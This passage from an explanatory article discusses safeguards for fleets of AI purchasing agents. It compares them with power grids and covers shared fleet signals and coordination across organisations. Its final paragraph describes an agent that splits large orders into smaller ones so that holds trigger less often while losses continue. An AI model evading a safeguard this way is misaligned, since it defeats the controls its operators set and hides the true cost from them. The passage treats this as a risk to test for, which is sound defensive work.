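| Paced restart | No known fleet test | Facebook's and AWS's recoveries |
| Delay before irreversible actions | Mathematical model by Nagaraj and Lee | Approval and settlement delays |

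The comparison with power grids is weakest where it depends on a shared signal. Inverters can measure the grid's frequency and traders can see a market price, but purchasing agents have no such measure of how the whole fleet is doing. The company could send them one, such as the percentage of orders on hold, but an error in it would mislead every agent.

Deciding which safeguard should act first is also harder with AI agents. Two agents can pass work back and forth, so neither is clearly upstream of the other, and they may belong to different companies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes systems run by one organisation, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The purchasing company can choose its own agents' thresholds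 and stop them all. It needs an agreement with its suppliers to coordinate its agents with theirs, and on the open internet it may not know whom to ask. Reid and colleagues therefore advise companies to work out the limits of their control before they deploy agents.

Finally, agents can adapt to a safeguard in ways that a relay can't. If a purchasing agent finds that large orders go on hold, it may split them into smaller ones to get the job done. The safeguard would then trigger less often while the company's losses stayed the same or grew. The company has to retest its limits whenever it changes the model or the agents' instructions, and should compare the number of halts with what the agents bought.
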